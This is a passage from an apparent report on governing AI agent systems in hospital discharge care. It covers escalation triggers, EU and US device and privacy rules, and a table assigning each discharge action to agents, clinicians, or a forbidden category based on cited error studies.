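The fourth trigger is deliberately broad because a narrower one would rely on the booking agent to judge which messages sound urgent, and that judgement was lacking in the headache simulation. The trigger will send nurses some harmless messages about parking, so the hospital needs enough nurses to review what it sends. The automatic reply should also tell patients how to get emergency help, because a nurse may not see the message immediately.

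Research on arrangements for running agent systems in healthcare contains more proposals than evidence. Li and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, escalation, clear responsibilities and ethics review, but they describe their framework as a proposal that still needs testing in healthcare organisations.

### Medical device and privacy rules

In the EU, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device of at least class IIa. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An outside body normally has to assess such software, and this requirement can also make it subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties. The medication agent could easily fall under these rules, while an agent that only books appointments probably doesn't.

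A hospital that makes a device for its own patients can avoid much of the normal EU procedure. To qualify, it must meet the general safety requirements, keep a quality management system, and justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It also can't transfer the device to another legal entity, so sharing a medication agent with a neighbouring hospital could end the exemption.

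In the US, federal law excludes software for administrative tasks such as scheduling from the definition of a medical device. It also excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, this software must not analyse medical images or signals, must make its recommendations to a health professional, and must let the professional review their basis independently. An agent that drafts a medication list with links to the drug chart has a reasonable chance of qualifying. It would be much harder to exclude if it wrote directly to the record, because no professional would review its output.

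The US privacy law HIPAA requires a hospital to have a contract with any vendor that handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. HIPAA's security rule requires unique user identities and a way to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, which is another reason not to let agents share an account. HIPAA also generally limits the use of data to the minimum necessary. A healthcare provider's requests for data to treat a patient are exempt, but a hospital shouldn't read this as permission to show every agent the full record. A hospital must notify affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach of unsecured data.

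The GDPR treats health data as a special category. Hospitals may process it to provide care if the people responsible for the processing are bound by professional secrecy. Large-scale processing also requires a data protection impact assessment. The hospital should complete this assessment before the shadow operation described in the chapter on testing, because that stage already uses real patients' records.

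### Which discharge actions can run alone

The table applies this evidence to the discharge system. "Alone" means that the system acts without a person approving each action, although staff still monitor it and check samples of its actions.

| Action | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the patient's record and compare it with the drug chart | Agents and software, alone | In Ghafouri's simulation, rules caught every wrong-patient fault and every tenfold dose error |
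| Draft a medication list | Agent, alone, as a draft only | The stroke agents made fewer errors than single models on past cases, but still omitted something in 24.5% |
| Send a letter that matches the approved list | Agent, alone, after a two-hour delay | No clinical study; ordinary software compares the drugs because judges are poor at spotting omissions |
| Book a routine follow-up | Agent, alone | No clinical study; staff can usually correct a mistake in time |
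| Approve the medication list | Doctor | In live care in Kenya, 7.8% of encounters included harmful advice |
| Send a letter that differs from the approved list | Clinician | No clinical study; a missing drug can cause serious harm |
| Respond to a patient who reports a symptom | Nurse or doctor | In simulated consultations, models rarely recognised that they needed more information |
| Decide that the patient can go home | Doctor, without a recommendation from the agents | No study of this decision; NOHARM found potential for severe harm from advice on other decisions |
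| Act on a record that doesn't match the run | Forbidden | Models often missed identity mismatches in the 1.2 million simulated tool calls |
| Prescribe, or change the final list without approval | Forbidden | A physician rated 5 of 30 outputs that had passed fixed rules as potentially harmful |

Doctors' approval is the most expensive requirement in the table, so the hospital will be tempted to relax it as models improve. Most of these studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may well give less harmful advice. But the hospital would need at least 15 days of discharges without a serious failure to show that the rate of such failures is probably below 0.1%, according to the calculation in the chapter on testing.
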